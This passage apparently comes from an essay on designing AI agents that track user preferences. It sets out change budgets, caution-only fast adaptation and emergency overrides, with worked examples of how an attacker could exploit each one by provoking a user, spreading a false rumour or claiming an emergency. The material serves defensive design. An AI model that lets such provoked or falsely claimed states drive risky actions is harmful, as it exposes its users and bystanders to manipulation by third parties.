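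Waiting can be irreversible too, as when a buyer is about to leave. The AI should therefore compare what the user would lose if it acts now with what she would lose if it waits.

### Budgets for total change

A cumulative budget is meant to slow a patient attacker. Suppose the capped estimate may not move more than 0.3 from where it stood at the start of each 100-step period. The attacker who uses ten-step outbursts and five-step pauses can then push the estimate only to 0.5 in the first period, and reaches 0.6 at step 115 instead of step 40, a delay of 75 steps. But the budget also holds a change the user endorses at 0.5, and the estimate reaches 0.6 at step 105 instead of step 20, a delay of 85 steps.

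The extra delay may still be worthwhile if large changes that the user endorses are rare, or if she can ask for an early review when she is calm. Without such a review, someone who had a child or lost a job might wait months for the AI to adapt.

Designers also have to decide which movements count against the budget. If movement back towards normal counts, a 15-step outburst that takes the estimate from 0.2 to 0.5 uses up the whole budget of 0.3, and the estimate stays at 0.5 for the remaining 85 steps, although the user has calmed down. An attacker could exploit this to keep the AI in a bad state. Returning to a level the user held for a long time should therefore not count against the budget.

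### Moving quickly only towards caution

Another option is to let the AI become more cautious at once but accept more risk only gradually. A passenger could then lengthen the following gap immediately but shorten it only slowly.

Capping only upward moves works well against repeated anger. With a cap of 0.02, each five-step pause brings the estimate from 0.4 back to about 0.21, so the next outburst has to raise it from almost its starting value. The estimate never gets much above 0.4, compared with 0.6 at step 40 when the cap applies in both directions.

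An attacker who wants to cause panic or paralysis can exploit the same rule. Suppose a user normally wants a level of 0.5, and a competitor spreads a false rumour about her supplier that frightens her into wanting 0.1 for two steps. The AI drops to 0.2 and stops placing orders. Once she has calmed down, the AI takes about 15 steps to return to 0.5, because the rule lets it move up only slowly.

One remedy is to let the AI return quickly to the level it held before the scare and apply the slow limit only above that level. Even then, the AI may not recover the orders it missed in the meantime, and the competitor may need only two steps if the scare comes just before a deadline.

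It can also be hard to tell which direction is cautious. Stopping a car in a motorway lane is dangerous, even though stopping is usually the cautious choice. Selling all of one's shares reduces future risk, but in a brief crash it can turn a temporary loss into a permanent one. A designer therefore has to decide which direction is cautious for each kind of action, and for some actions neither direction is safe enough for the AI to adapt quickly.

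### Emergencies

In an emergency, the user has good reason to want something different immediately. A rate limit on every choice would keep a car on the scenic route its passenger usually prefers, even if the passenger were bleeding and needed a hospital. The limit should therefore cover only choices where a sudden change is dangerous. The car can head for the nearest hospital at once, because a false alarm would cause little more than a detour.

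The AI can apply the same reasoning to other actions. Calling an ambulance, pulling over at the next safe place and warning a relative all do limited harm if there turns out to be no emergency. Designers can approve such actions in advance so that the AI can take them on the user's word alone.

Before taking more dangerous actions, the AI needs evidence that doesn't come from the user's state of mind. A smoke sensor, a crash report or a call from the hospital's listed number can let the AI tell a real emergency from a provoked order within seconds. Using such evidence is consistent with the delay argument, because the two cases no longer look identical to the AI.

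Saying "emergency" shouldn't be enough to lift every limit. An angry passenger could say it to make the car tailgate, and a scammer could tell a frightened mother to say it when she sends money. The AI should relax only the limits relevant to the emergency the user describes. A medical emergency justifies a faster route to the hospital, but not a higher limit on payments to strangers.

Any change the AI makes in an emergency should be temporary and shouldn't affect its estimate of the user's normal preferences. A passenger who once needed to reach hospital quickly hasn't asked for fast driving next week. The AI should still record the event so that the user can see if someone keeps triggering emergencies.

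Some cases remain hard. Suppose a passenger says that a man walking towards the car has a gun, and orders the car to drive through a red light. The car's cameras don't detect a gun, but they show that the junction is clear. If ignoring a true warning would do ten times as much harm as acting on a false one, the car should go unless more than ten in eleven such warnings are false. But if a cyclist is crossing, obeying could kill a bystander, so the car should look for another way out.
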